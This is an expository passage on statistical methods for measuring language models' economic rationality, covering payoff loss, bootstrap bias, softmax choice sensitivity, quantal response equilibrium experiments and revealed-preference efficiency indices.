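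Even when the payoffs are known, inferring a model's strategy from its moves introduces error. Suppose a model plays rock, paper and scissors with exactly equal probability, so its exploitability is zero. Over 100 rounds, the observed frequencies will differ from one third by chance. An opponent who chose the best response to those frequencies would win about $0.085 a round on average, and the researcher would measure this as the model's exploitability.

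### How noise inflates the loss

In many tasks nobody can calculate the payoffs. The value of a negotiating strategy, for example, depends on what the other side writes back. The researcher then plays each strategy many times and averages the results. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) calls the resulting table of estimated payoffs an empirical game. The natural estimate of the loss is

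measured loss = (highest average payoff among the actions) − (average payoff of the model's action)

This estimate is too high on average. Suppose five actions are equally good, payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, and the researcher simulates each action 100 times. Each average has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1. The highest of five independent normal draws lies 1.163 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the highest of the five averages is expected to exceed the true payoff by about 0.116. The average for the model's action has no such bias. The expected measured loss is therefore about 0.116, although the true loss is 0.

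The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations and grows slowly with the number of actions:

| Equally good actions | 100 simulations each | 1,000 each | 10,000 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.116 | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.187 | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.251 | 0.079 | 0.025 |

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the highest of several unbiased averages is never too low in expectation. It is too high unless the truly best options are certain to come out on top. He also gives a limit on the bias that holds for any distribution of payoffs, which is 0.2 in the five-action example.

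If one action is better than the rest by five standard errors, the bias almost disappears, because the same action has the highest estimate nearly every time. The bias matters most for models that choose well among several good options, because their true loss is close to zero and noise can make up most of the measured loss.

### Searching too few deviations

A researcher who tests only some of the possible deviations may miss the best one. Without noise, the result is a lower bound:

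highest gain among the deviations tested ≤ highest gain among all deviations

Long games have an enormous number of strategies, so researchers often train a program to find a good response. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, by trial and error to play a negotiation game against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model at its low reasoning setting. The smaller model did badly at first but began to exploit its opponent after roughly 50 training steps, sometimes by misstating which side had the stronger hand. If the researchers had stopped after 30 steps, they would have found no weakness. The same kind of training failed to exploit agents trained with a method called Advantage Alignment. This is evidence that those agents are harder to exploit, but a stronger learner might still find a way.

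*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used trained opponents to test Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker. The opponents won about 1 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later versions. Solly probably became harder to beat, but the same drop could occur if the trained opponents fell further short of the best response as Solly improved.

When a study has both noisy payoffs and an incomplete search, the measured loss could be too high or too low. In the five-action example, an untested sixth action might have a payoff 0.5 higher than the others. The measured loss would still average 0.116, while the true loss would be 0.5.

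### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails at a tie

The bootstrap is a common way to calculate a confidence interval for an estimate. The researcher draws a new data set of the same size from the original data, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method works well for an average in a large sample, but it can fail for a maximum.

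In the five-action example, each resampled average contains the noise in the original data plus new noise from the resampling. The new noise pushes the maximum up a second time. The bootstrapped losses average about 0.164, compared with a measured loss of 0.116 and a true loss of 0.

A nominal 95% interval can have 0% coverage. Suppose the true loss is zero and the model chooses among the five actions with equal probability, so its payoff is the average over all five. The highest of five unequal numbers is always above their average, so essentially every bootstrapped loss is positive. The lower end of the interval is then above zero in every study, and the interval never contains the true loss.

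Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, prove more generally that if the underlying estimates are approximately normal in large samples, the standard bootstrap works for a function of them only where that function is fully differentiable. The maximum of two averages has a kink where their true values are equal, so the bootstrap fails there. More simulations don't fix this when the values are exactly tied, and when they are nearly tied, more simulations help only once the noise is small compared with the gap. Fang and Santos propose a different resampling method that separately estimates how the function behaves near the true values. For a maximum, this means estimating which options are tied for the top.

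### Better estimates and intervals

One remedy is to use one set of simulations to choose the best deviation and another to measure its payoff, much as a researcher scores a fitted utility function on held-out problems. For the five tied actions, the expected value of the estimated loss is then zero, which matches the true loss.

This method can make the estimated loss too low, because the first set may pick the wrong action. Suppose a model's action is 0.1 worse than the only alternative, again with a standard deviation of 1 and 100 simulations of each. Using all the data for both steps gives an average estimate of 0.120. Choosing with half the data and measuring with the other half gives 0.069, which is further from the true loss of 0.1. As van Hasselt notes, no estimator of the maximum is unbiased in general, even for normally distributed payoffs. Splitting the data is still useful for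 showing that a loss exists, because the true gain from any particular deviation can't exceed the true loss.

An interval for the full loss has to account for all deviations at once. The researcher can calculate a lower and an upper limit for the gain from each one, then take the highest lower limit and the highest upper limit:

max (lower limits) ≤ payoff loss ≤ max (upper limits)

The upper end of the interval is correct whenever the upper limit for the truly best deviation is correct, so ordinary limits are enough. The lower end can be wrong if any of the lower limits is too high, so each of those has to be stricter. With four alternatives to the model's action, a simple correction divides the permitted 2.5% chance of error by four, which moves the lower limits from 1.96 to 2.50 standard errors below the estimates. For the five tied actions, a typical interval runs from 0 to about 0.38,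 which is wide but contains the true value.

This assumes that the researcher chose the strategy before seeing the simulations. If the same data also helped choose the strategy, the upper limits must all hold at once too. For this case, Nie and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, if every payoff in the table is within some margin of its true value, exploitability before rescaling is within twice that margin of its true value, whatever the strategies. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, obtain guarantees of this kind with far fewer simulations by accounting for the variance of the payoffs.

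Wiedenbeck and colleagues use the bootstrap for a more limited purpose, to estimate how large the true loss might be for a strategy profile that looks like an equilibrium in a simulated game's estimated payoffs. They resample the observations behind every payoff in the table, recalculate the profile's loss each time, and take the 95th percentile as an upper bound. If one simulation produces payoffs for several players, they resample those payoffs together to preserve the correlation between them.

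They know of no proof that this works, so they tested it on thousands of artificial games with known true payoffs. In one set, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 100 and a lot of noise, the bound held for 92.4% of the pure-strategy equilibria with 10 observations per payoff and for 94.7% with 100. The bound fell from 34.4 to 1.5 with the extra observations. In tests where sampling stopped as soon as the results looked good enough, the bound sometimes held only about 90% of the time.

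The true loss can be far below the upper bound. In an example from *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the field, the bootstrapped losses average 0.24 and the upper bound is 0.72, but the true loss is 0.01.

The tie problem does less harm here because Wiedenbeck and colleagues report an upper bound. For a strategy fixed in advance, the 95th percentile of the largest gain is at least as high as the 95th percentile of the gain from the truly best deviation. In large samples, the bound should therefore hold at least 95% of the time. This guarantee doesn't cover a profile picked because it looked like an equilibrium, since profiles picked that way tend to have measured losses that are too low. In their tests, the upward bias of the maximum probably offset much of this effect.

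### Rational value risk

*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) applies payoff loss to mathematics, programming and chat. Qian and He argue that a model trained towards the right values may still not give the answers that score best by those values. They call the payoff lost relative to the best possible answer "rational value risk".

Since nobody can search all possible answers, they propose sampling K answers to each of M problems and using the best of the K as a stand-in:

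estimated risk = (1/MK) Σ Σ (utility of the best of the K answers − utility of each answer)

They usually sampled 64 answers per problem at a temperature of 1. The table shows some of their results for four open-weight models from 2024. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH and MathArena contain competition problems, and HumanEval asks for short Python functions. In AlpacaEval, another model judges chat responses.

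| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Tülu-3-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.220 | 0.094 | 0.139 | 0.042 |
| MATH | 0.530 | 0.102 | 0.342 | 0.062 |
| HumanEval | 0.569 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.270 |
| MathArena | 0.997 | 0.913 | 0.992 | 0.885 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.402 | 0.361 | 0.166 | 0.079 |

On MathArena, they also tested GPT-5.2 (0.510), GPT-5.5 (0.431) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.414). With only 60 problems, the 95% intervals extend about 0.10 on either side, so these results don't establish a ranking of the three models.

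For the mathematics and programming tasks, Qian and He set the utility of the rational answer to 1 instead of using the best-of-K formula. A correct answer also scores 1, so the risk is the share of wrong answers. Their check on the number of samples confirms this. With K = 1, the best-of-K formula must give zero, because the best of one answer is that answer, but they report 0.142 for Tülu-3-8B on GSM8K. Because the reference is fixed, their bootstrap over problems involves no maximum and avoids the tie problem.

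A fixed reference of 1 makes it impossible to separate irrationality from lack of ability, because a model that can't solve a problem has the same loss as one that can solve it but doesn't give the right answer. Formatting errors also add to the loss. On MATH, 27.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers had no final answer in the required box, which accounts for about half of its risk of 0.530.

For chat, the reference is an answer from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that answer may not be the best possible one. The estimated risk can therefore be negative, which a loss measured against the best possible answer can't be. It was −0.002 when Qwen2.5-72B judged its own responses on AlpacaEval.

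The best-of-K formula would have a different flaw, making the weakest models look the most rational. It gives only a lower bound on the loss, because sampling may miss the best answer. If a model never solves a problem, its best sampled answer is as bad as the rest, so the measured loss on that problem is zero. Llama-3.1-8B got about 0.3% of its 3,840 MathArena answers right, so it solved at most 13 of the 60 problems at least once. Its best-of-64 loss is therefore at most 0.21, compared with the published 0.997.

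Noise from an unreliable judge has the opposite effect and inflates the estimate. Suppose every answer is equally good and the judge votes at random for or against each one. With five votes per answer, half the answers win a majority. The best of 64 almost certainly includes a winner, so the measured loss is about 0.5 although the true loss is zero. Qian and He's error bound rules this out by assuming that the judge's preferences are far enough from even. But with 300 prompts and 64 answers each, meeting that condition at 95% confidence would take at least 28 votes per answer, so no judge could meet it with five.

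The best of K answers is a demanding standard even with a perfect judge, because someone has to identify the best answer. A majority vote needs no answer key. In Qian and He's tests on MATH, Llama-3.1-8B's risk fell from 0.530 for single answers to 0.451 with two votes and 0.212 with 32. The first drop probably comes from ignoring responses with no boxed answer, since two votes are otherwise no more accurate than one. The second drop, of 0.239, is payoff the model could have gained from its own answers by using 16 times as much computation as two votes need. Whether giving up that payoff was irrational depends on how much the extra computation is worth.

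## Fitting a choice-sensitivity parameter

Payoff loss measures how much a model gives up on average, but not whether it makes many small mistakes or a few large ones. Choice sensitivity, λ, describes how the probability of a mistake depends on the payoff lost by making it. A researcher who knows λ can predict a model's choices at stakes it wasn't tested on, which an error rate or a payoff loss alone doesn't allow. These predictions assume that choices follow a softmax rule, and language models' choices often don't.

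### The softmax rule and its likelihood

Under the softmax rule, the agent picks option *a* with probability proportional to exp(λ·U(a)). The probability of picking a best option always rises with λ, but the probability of picking an inferior one can rise too. With options worth 10, 9 and 0, the probability of picking the option worth 9 starts at 33% when λ is 0, climbs to about 42% at λ = 0.2, and then falls towards zero. This happens because a small λ makes the option worth 0 much less likely but barely separates 9 from 10.

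To estimate λ, the researcher looks for the value that makes the observed choices most probable. This means maximising the log-likelihood, where the outer sum runs over all the choices the model made:

log L(λ) = Σ [λ·U(choice made) − log Σ exp(λ·U(c))]

As Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points out, this curve has no false peaks if the utilities are fixed. At the top its slope is zero, which gives

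average utility of the choices made = average utility that the softmax rule predicts

The fitted λ is the value at which a softmax agent would lose the same amount of payoff as the model did. On a fixed set of problems, λ and payoff loss therefore rank models in the same order. Unlike payoff loss, λ also predicts which problems the model gets wrong.

This property also makes λ sensitive to single errors on problems with large gaps. Suppose a model faces 100 problems with a gap of $1 between the two options and 100 with a gap of $20. It gets 27 of the $1 problems wrong and none of the $20 problems, so λ is about 1 per dollar. If a parser misreads one correct answer to a $20 problem as wrong, the measured loss rises from $27 to $47 and the fitted λ drops to 0.30. At that value, the softmax rule predicts 42 errors on the $1 problems, but the model made 27.

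### Mistakes that ignore the stakes

The main alternative to softmax is the constant-error model, which Camerer and Harless used for human choices. It has a single error probability, and the best estimate of it is the share of wrong choices. The model could describe an agent that misreads one question in ten, or one whose answers sometimes fail to parse.

We can distinguish the softmax model from the constant-error model only if the stakes vary. Suppose a language model faces 100 problems with a $1 gap and 100 with a $4 gap, and makes 27 errors on the first set and 2 on the second. A softmax model with λ = 1 predicts about 27 and 2. The best constant-error model predicts 14.5 on each set, and the data are about two million times less probable under it than under the softmax model. If the language model had instead made 15 and 14 errors, the best softmax fit would predict 36 and 9, and the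 constant-error model would fit much better.

The problems should differ only in their stakes. If the $4 problems also have simpler arithmetic, the error rate may fall for that reason. A safer design is to give the model the same problem twice, with every payoff multiplied by ten the second time.

A researcher can also fit both kinds of error at once by adding a small constant chance of a random answer to the softmax rule. The constant then accounts for accidents like the misread $20 answer, and λ stays close to 1.

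### From λ to an error rate

For two options whose utilities differ by *d*, the softmax rule gives

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(λd))

One λ therefore implies many error rates. The table shows them for λ = 1 per dollar.

| Gap between the options | Error rate | Payoff loss per choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.10 | 47.5% | $0.05 |
| $0.50 | 37.8% | $0.19 |
| $1 | 26.9% | $0.27 |
| $2 | 11.9% | $0.24 |
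| $5 | 0.7% | $0.03 |

The average payoff loss is largest when the gap between the options' payoffs is moderate, because small mistakes lose little and a softmax agent rarely makes large ones. With two options, the average loss is at most about 0.28/λ, whatever the gap. This partly supports the conversion λ = 1/ε that Guo and colleagues use. An agent with that λ sometimes makes errors larger than ε, but its average loss on a two-option problem stays below 0.28ε.

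The error rate also depends on the number of options. If one option is best and the other *n* − 1 are all worse by *d*, the error rate is (n − 1) / (n − 1 + exp(λd)). With λd = 2, that is 12% for two options and 55% for ten.

Calculating λ from an error rate requires the gap d, since λ = ln((1 − error rate) / error rate) / d for two options. Using an average gap doesn't work. For agent A in the earlier comparison, the 20% error rate and an average gap of $5.05 would give λ = 0.27 instead of the best-fitting 4.05.

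### Quantal response equilibrium

In a game, the utility of a move depends on what the other player does, and the other player may also be noisy. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium (1995) extends the softmax rule to games. An equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities in which each player applies the rule to expected payoffs calculated from the other player's actual probabilities. At λ = 0 everyone moves at random, and as λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

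*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. Row earns *ku* if they choose Top and Left, 2*u* if they choose Bottom and Right, and *u* otherwise, where *u* is a base prize in dollars and the multiplier *k* is 2, 4 or 8. Column earns 2*u* if they choose Top and Right or Bottom and Left, and *u* otherwise.

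In the Nash equilibrium, each player's mix has to leave the other indifferent between their options, so raising a player's own prize changes only the opponent's behaviour. Row plays Top half the time at every *k*, because Column's prizes never change. Column plays Left with probability 1/*k*, which falls as Row's big prize grows.

A quantal response equilibrium predicts something different. If *p* is the probability of Top and *q* the probability of Left, it solves

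p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λu(kq − 1))) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(λu(2p − 1)))

For k = 8 the solutions are:

| λu | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 43% |
| 1 | 84% | 33% |
| 2 | 82% | 22% |
| 5 | 68% | 14% |
| 20 | 55% | 13% |
| Infinity (Nash) | 50% | 12.5% |

A noisy Column player plays Left too often, which makes Top attractive to Row. Noisy but well-informed players would therefore show some attraction to their own big prize. But no value of λ makes Row play Top more than about 85% of the time, because a sufficiently sensitive Column player would respond by playing Right.

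### Six models play matching pennies

Foster tested three models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) through their providers' interfaces and three open-weight models on local hardware. The open-weight models answered both with and without reasoning, and the others always reasoned. Each prompt had twelve versions, which varied the letters that named the moves and their order. The models made each decision in a new conversation, against "another participant" and for hypothetical payoffs. The table shows the results for a base prize of $100, with 480 answers per cell for the open-weight models and 120 for the others.

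| Model | Top, k = 4 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| **With reasoning** | | | | |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 93% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 98% | 38% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.6% | 99.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 99.6% | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 95.6% | 96.7% | 47.7% | 46.7% |
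| **Without reasoning** | | | | |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.3% | 67.3% | 55.8% | 54.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 92.3% | 39.2% | 39.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 53.8% | 53.1% | 52.5% | 49.6% |

With reasoning, every model's choices as Row followed its own prize. At k = 8, the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of answers across all three base prizes, compared with 96% for people in the original experiment with this game. Reasoning moved the open-weight models further from equilibrium in that role.

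These shares are too high for a quantal response equilibrium with one λ for both players, which allows at most 85%. Giving each role its own λ wouldn't make the equilibrium fit either. At k = 4, Top is the better move only if Column plays Left more than a quarter of the time. Claude Haiku, Gemini, Qwen and Gemma all played Left less often than that as Column, yet mostly chose Top as Row. More noise would bring the predicted share of Top closer to 50%, but not above it.

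The models' written reasoning suggests that the problem is their beliefs. Foster read a sample of answers and found that Gemini, as Row, usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would go for the big prize, and played Right. These beliefs contradict each other, but a quantal response equilibrium assumes that each player's beliefs about the other are correct. Foster notes that level-k reasoning produces the same pattern if Gemini plays as a level-1 Row and a level-2 Column.

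Many other answers worked out the equilibrium mix and then settled on one move. One of Gemma's answers contained the words "But since I have to pick one," and gave Top. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix, both moves have the same expected payoff, so choosing Top every time loses nothing and λ has no effect on the prediction. The habit lowers the payoff only if an opponent notices it and adjusts.

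Foster also tested whether the models could randomize as instructed, by telling them to choose one letter with a stated probability. When the probabilities were unequal, the reasoning models almost always chose the likelier letter, even when the odds were only 2 to 1. A tool that supplied random numbers cut the average error in their frequencies from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game, however, models could ignore the tool, and Gemma used it in only 7% of decisions at the two higher multipliers. Even with the tool available, an opponent who had studied past choices could earn 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models, but had no detectable gain against Claude Haiku or GPT-6 Luna.

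Foster's results on stakes bear directly on fitting λ. The base prizes were $10, $100 and $1,000, and a tenfold increase changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points. If λ were a fixed number per dollar, multiplying the prizes by ten would have the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. In the equilibrium above, raising λu from 0.5 to 5 cuts Column's share of Left from 43% to 14%. The models did respond to *k*, which changes one prize relative to the others, so they seem to compare payoffs with each other and largely ignore their absolute size. The test is weak where a model already chose one move nearly every time, and real money might matter more than hypothetical prizes.

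Without reasoning at k = 4, Gemma always chose Top when it was listed first and never when it was listed second. Top's overall share was exactly 50%, so fitting λ to the pooled choices would give zero, the value for pure chance, even though the order of the options determined every answer. Adding a position term to the model, or fitting each order separately, would reveal this effect.

### Bluffing and cooperation

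*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) fits λ to two games played by seven models from 2024 and 2025. It corrects an earlier version from March 2026.

In the bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points. Each player also sets a threshold for challenging the other's claim. If a challenge exposes a bluff, the bluffer loses 4 points and the challenger gains 4. If the claim was true, the challenger loses 2 points and the accused player gains 2.

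Five language models gave enough usable answers. To check the softmax model, the researchers fitted it to 70% of the games and tested it on the rest, looking only at whether a player with a low number (1 to 3) bluffed. They compared it with a non-strategic rule, a constant bluffing rate for each language model. The last two columns show the geometric mean of the probabilities that each rule gave to the language model's actual choices. A coin flip would score 0.50.

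| Model | λ (95% interval) | Bluffing rate | Constant rate | Softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 (0.93 to 1.31) | 11% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 (0.73 to 1.00) | 29% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 (0.70 to 0.86) | 71% | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 (0.56 to 0.68) | 63% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 (0.47 to 0.58) | 73% | 0.54 | 0.50 |

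The intervals for λ are narrow and clearly above zero, but the softmax model predicts bluffing no better than a coin flip. The problem may be the utilities rather than the softmax rule. Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed λ using payoffs from an early design of the game, in which players earned the value they claimed, but the models played under different rules. Also, some bluffs are good moves, so a constant bluffing rate is not the same as a constant error rate.

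The other game was a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 15 rounds. The fitted λ was zero for all six models with usable data, which corresponds to random play, even though the models cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten. The estimate is zero because the models' choices earned no more than random ones would have under the utilities the researchers assumed. A λ of zero can therefore come from very regular behaviour directed at a different goal.

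The seventh model, Kimi K2, had a λ of 1.10 in this game in the March version. In 78% of its rounds, it used up its 1,024-token limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software recorded each empty answer as a defection. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the estimate because it reflected how the parser handled empty answers rather than how the model chose.

### What choices cannot reveal

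Even a correct softmax model leaves some things undetermined, including the scale of λ, which changes with the units of utility, as in the earlier example with cents. Helzner fixes the scale by setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. This makes λ comparable across problems that share the same outcomes, but not across studies whose best and worst outcomes differ. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also report λ multiplied by the average payoff range. This product has no units and runs from 1.77 to 3.80 in the bluffing game.

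If a model picks the best option every time, a higher λ always fits better, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. The data still provide a lower limit. After 20 correct choices between an outcome worth 1 and an outcome worth 0, for example, any λ below about 1.8 would have produced that perfect record less than 5% of the time. However, those 20 choices can't show whether λ is 5 or 500.

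A Bayesian analysis gives a finite estimate, but the estimate depends largely on the prior. Helzner uses a prior with a median of 1 in most of the simulations and one with a median of about 20 for an experiment on sampling temperature. For the 20 perfect choices, the first prior gives a median estimate of about 4.4 and the second gives about 20. Harder problems, with smaller gaps between the options, would do more than a better prior to determine the sensitivity parameter.

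A researcher who doesn't know the model's beliefs and utilities has to estimate them from the same choices used to fit the sensitivity parameter. An outcome with a utility of 0.6 and a believed probability of 50% contributes 0.30 to expected utility, and so does an outcome with a utility of 0.5 and a believed probability of 60%. Choices depend on total expected utility, so they barely distinguish these two cases.

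Helzner measured how much this matters by simulating agents with known parameter values and trying to recover them. The agents chose among 15 options with three possible outcomes, and formed beliefs from five features of each option. The method recovered λ well. The 90% interval contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulations, the expected share, although estimates for very sensitive agents were less precise and tended to be too low. The estimates of beliefs and utilities were imprecise, and their errors were correlated.

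Doubling the number of choices from 25 to 50 cut the typical error in λ by 27%, with a 90% interval from 15% to 38.5%. This is close to the 29% that the usual square-root rule predicts, so halving the error takes about four times as many choices.

Lotteries with stated odds should help in principle, because they take beliefs out of the calculation. With enough different lotteries, the utilities can be recovered mathematically. But replacing 25 of the 50 choices with such lotteries narrowed the intervals for the utilities by only 0.8% and did not detectably improve the estimate of λ. Helzner had not chosen the lotteries to be as informative as possible, and a better set might help more.

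These simulations show that the method works when the agent follows the softmax rule. With a real model, a low λ could also mean that the model maximises something other than expected utility, makes errors of another kind, or changes its preferences from one question to the next. A model that dislikes unknown odds might still get a high λ, because pessimistic beliefs in the fit can account for its caution.

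### Fitting attitudes to risk and loss

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced expected utility with prospect theory, a description of how people choose between gambles. The theory has three parameters. One reduces the value of each extra dollar, so that $200 is worth less than twice as much as $100. Another makes losses count more than gains, and the third distorts probabilities. The researchers gave each of seven models 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times per pair, at a temperature of 0.7, and told the models not to calculate expected values.

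The theory met the researchers' standard for an acceptable fit in five of the seven models, but even in those five its predictions were far off. For Qwen2.5-32B, the predicted probability of choosing the safer lottery was off by 16 percentage points on average. With 256 answers per pair, sampling noise explains at most about 3 of those points.

Wang and colleagues fixed choice sensitivity at 1, so the other parameters have to account for any randomness in the choices. Suppose a model values money linearly and chooses between $100 and $64, both certain, with a sensitivity of 0.05 per dollar. It takes the $100 about 86% of the time. A fit with sensitivity fixed at 1 can reproduce this rate only by raising the dollar amounts to a power of about 0.48, which looks like strong risk aversion even though the choice involves no risk. The published powers mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.6, which Wang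 and colleagues interpret as risk aversion, but noise in the choices may explain part of this result.

To test how stable the parameters were, the researchers replaced the numerical odds given to the five open-weight models with phrases such as "highly likely". They first worked out what probability each phrase stood for by having the model choose between the phrase and various numbers. With numerical odds, Qwen2.5-32B weighed losses 1.21 times as heavily as gains, with a 95% interval from 1.13 to 1.30. In the four versions with phrases, the estimates were 1.34, 0.95, 2.01 and 1.82. For Mistral-7B, the estimate ranged from 0.01 to 2.26. The exponent on money was steadier for most models.

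Part of this movement may come from imperfect translation of numbers into phrases. For Qwen2.5-32B, the phrases that replaced probabilities of 10% and 90% correspond to 32% and 68% under the study's own conversion. The phrases matched the numbers closely for Qwen2.5-7B, but its loss weight still jumped from 0.01 to 4.00, the two ends of the estimates' range.

The intervals are narrow because each lottery has 256 answers and because the researchers computed the intervals by simulating new choices from the fitted model, which assumes that the fitted model is correct. The intervals show how much the estimate would vary if the same 35 questions were asked again in the same words. Changing the wording moved Qwen2.5-32B's loss weight by up to 0.80, about ten times the half-width of its original interval.

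## Testing consistency without assuming a utility function

The efficiency index is calculated from only the prices, the budgets and what the model bought, so unlike a fitted λ, it doesn't depend on utilities the researcher assumes.

### The generalised axiom

Suppose a shopper buys bundle A when bundle B costs no more than the budget. Economists say that A is directly revealed preferred to B. If B is in turn revealed preferred to C, then A is revealed preferred to C as well, and such chains can have any length. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is a condition on these comparisons:

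if A is revealed preferred to B, then A did not cost less than the budget when the shopper bought B

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat published a theorem linking this condition to utility maximisation, and Hal Varian turned the result into practical tests in 1982. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states the theorem as follows: a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase the best one within its budget. If the purchases satisfy GARP, no further test of them can reject utility maximisation. Many different utility functions may fit the purchases, and the theorem doesn't identify which one the shopper has.

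For example, a shopper with an income of 10 violates consistency by buying 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second when their prices are 1 and 2, but 4 units of the first and 2 of the second when the prices are 2 and 1.

| Prices | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | 10, bought | 8 |
| (2, 1) | 8 | 10, bought |

Each time, the shopper could have bought the other bundle and had 2 left to spend on more of either good. No utility function that rises with quantity can fit these choices, because it would have to rank each bundle above the other.

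Afriat's theorem turns this argument into algebra. Each purchase *t* needs a utility number U_t and a positive value of money m_t such that, for every other purchase *s*,

U_s − U_t ≤ m_t · (cost of bundle *s* at the prices of purchase *t* − budget for purchase *t*)

In the example, this requires U₂ − U₁ ≤ −2m₁ and U₁ − U₂ ≤ −2m₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(m₁ + m₂), which can't hold if both values of money are positive.

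To find the efficiency index, the researcher lowers *e*, the share of each budget that counts as available, until the contradictions disappear. Here they disappear at 0.8, when the two bundles can have equal utility. For example, the utility function min(x + 2y, 2x + y) gives both bundles a utility of 8, and no bundle that costs 8 or less at either set of prices has a higher utility. The index is therefore 0.8, which is 0.2 short of 1.

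With many purchases, a contradiction is a loop in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next. Breaking one link removes the contradiction. As *e* falls, the first link to break is the one where the next bundle would cost the largest share of the budget. The index is the lowest of these largest shares across all loops, or 1 if there are none.

Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose a shopper with 10 to spend buys (5, 5) at prices of 1 and 1, and with 18 to spend buys (8, 2) at prices of 2 and 1. The second bundle would have cost exactly 10 at the first prices, and the first bundle would have cost only 15 at the second prices. These choices violate GARP, but any *e* below 1 breaks the exact tie and removes the violation, so the index is still 1. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range makes such ties practically impossible.

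### What an index of 0.8 means

A shopper with an index of 0.8 can waste more than 20% of their income, although many papers say that the index means exactly 20%. In the example above, the waste is 20%, because buying each bundle at the other prices would cost 16 in total instead of 20. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives a case where it is higher. A shopper makes two purchases for 1 each. At the other purchase's prices, one bundle would have cost 0.8 and the other 0.5. The index is still 0.8, but buying each bundle at the other's prices would save 0.7 of the 2 spent, or 35%.

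Echenique accepts a narrower reading, that some utility function exists for which the shopper could never have reached the same utility while spending over 20% less. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index on similar grounds and finds no difficulty in interpreting it.

A single conflict can determine the index, which is a more serious problem for comparing models. In another of Echenique's examples, Alice and Bob each make ten purchases and switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice uses one set for nine purchases and the other for the tenth, while Bob alternates, yet both have an index of 0.8.

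*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) defines the Houtman–Maks index as the largest fraction of the choices that together satisfy GARP. The index distinguishes Alice, who scores 0.9 because her only conflicts involve her tenth purchase, from Bob, who scores 0.5. However, the index can be very slow to compute for large data sets.

### The GPT budget study

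Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, applied this method to a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. In each run, the model decided 25 times how to divide 100 points between two goods at randomly generated prices. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each of the four versions 100 times at temperature 0, which produced 10,000 decisions. They also recruited 347 people and randomly assigned them to the original task or to one of two variations.

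The model violated GARP in only 5 of the 100 runs for risk, 11 for time, 19 for social choices and 8 for food. Its average index was higher than people's in every domain:

| Domain | People, original task | GPT-3.5, original task | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, eleven options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
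| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

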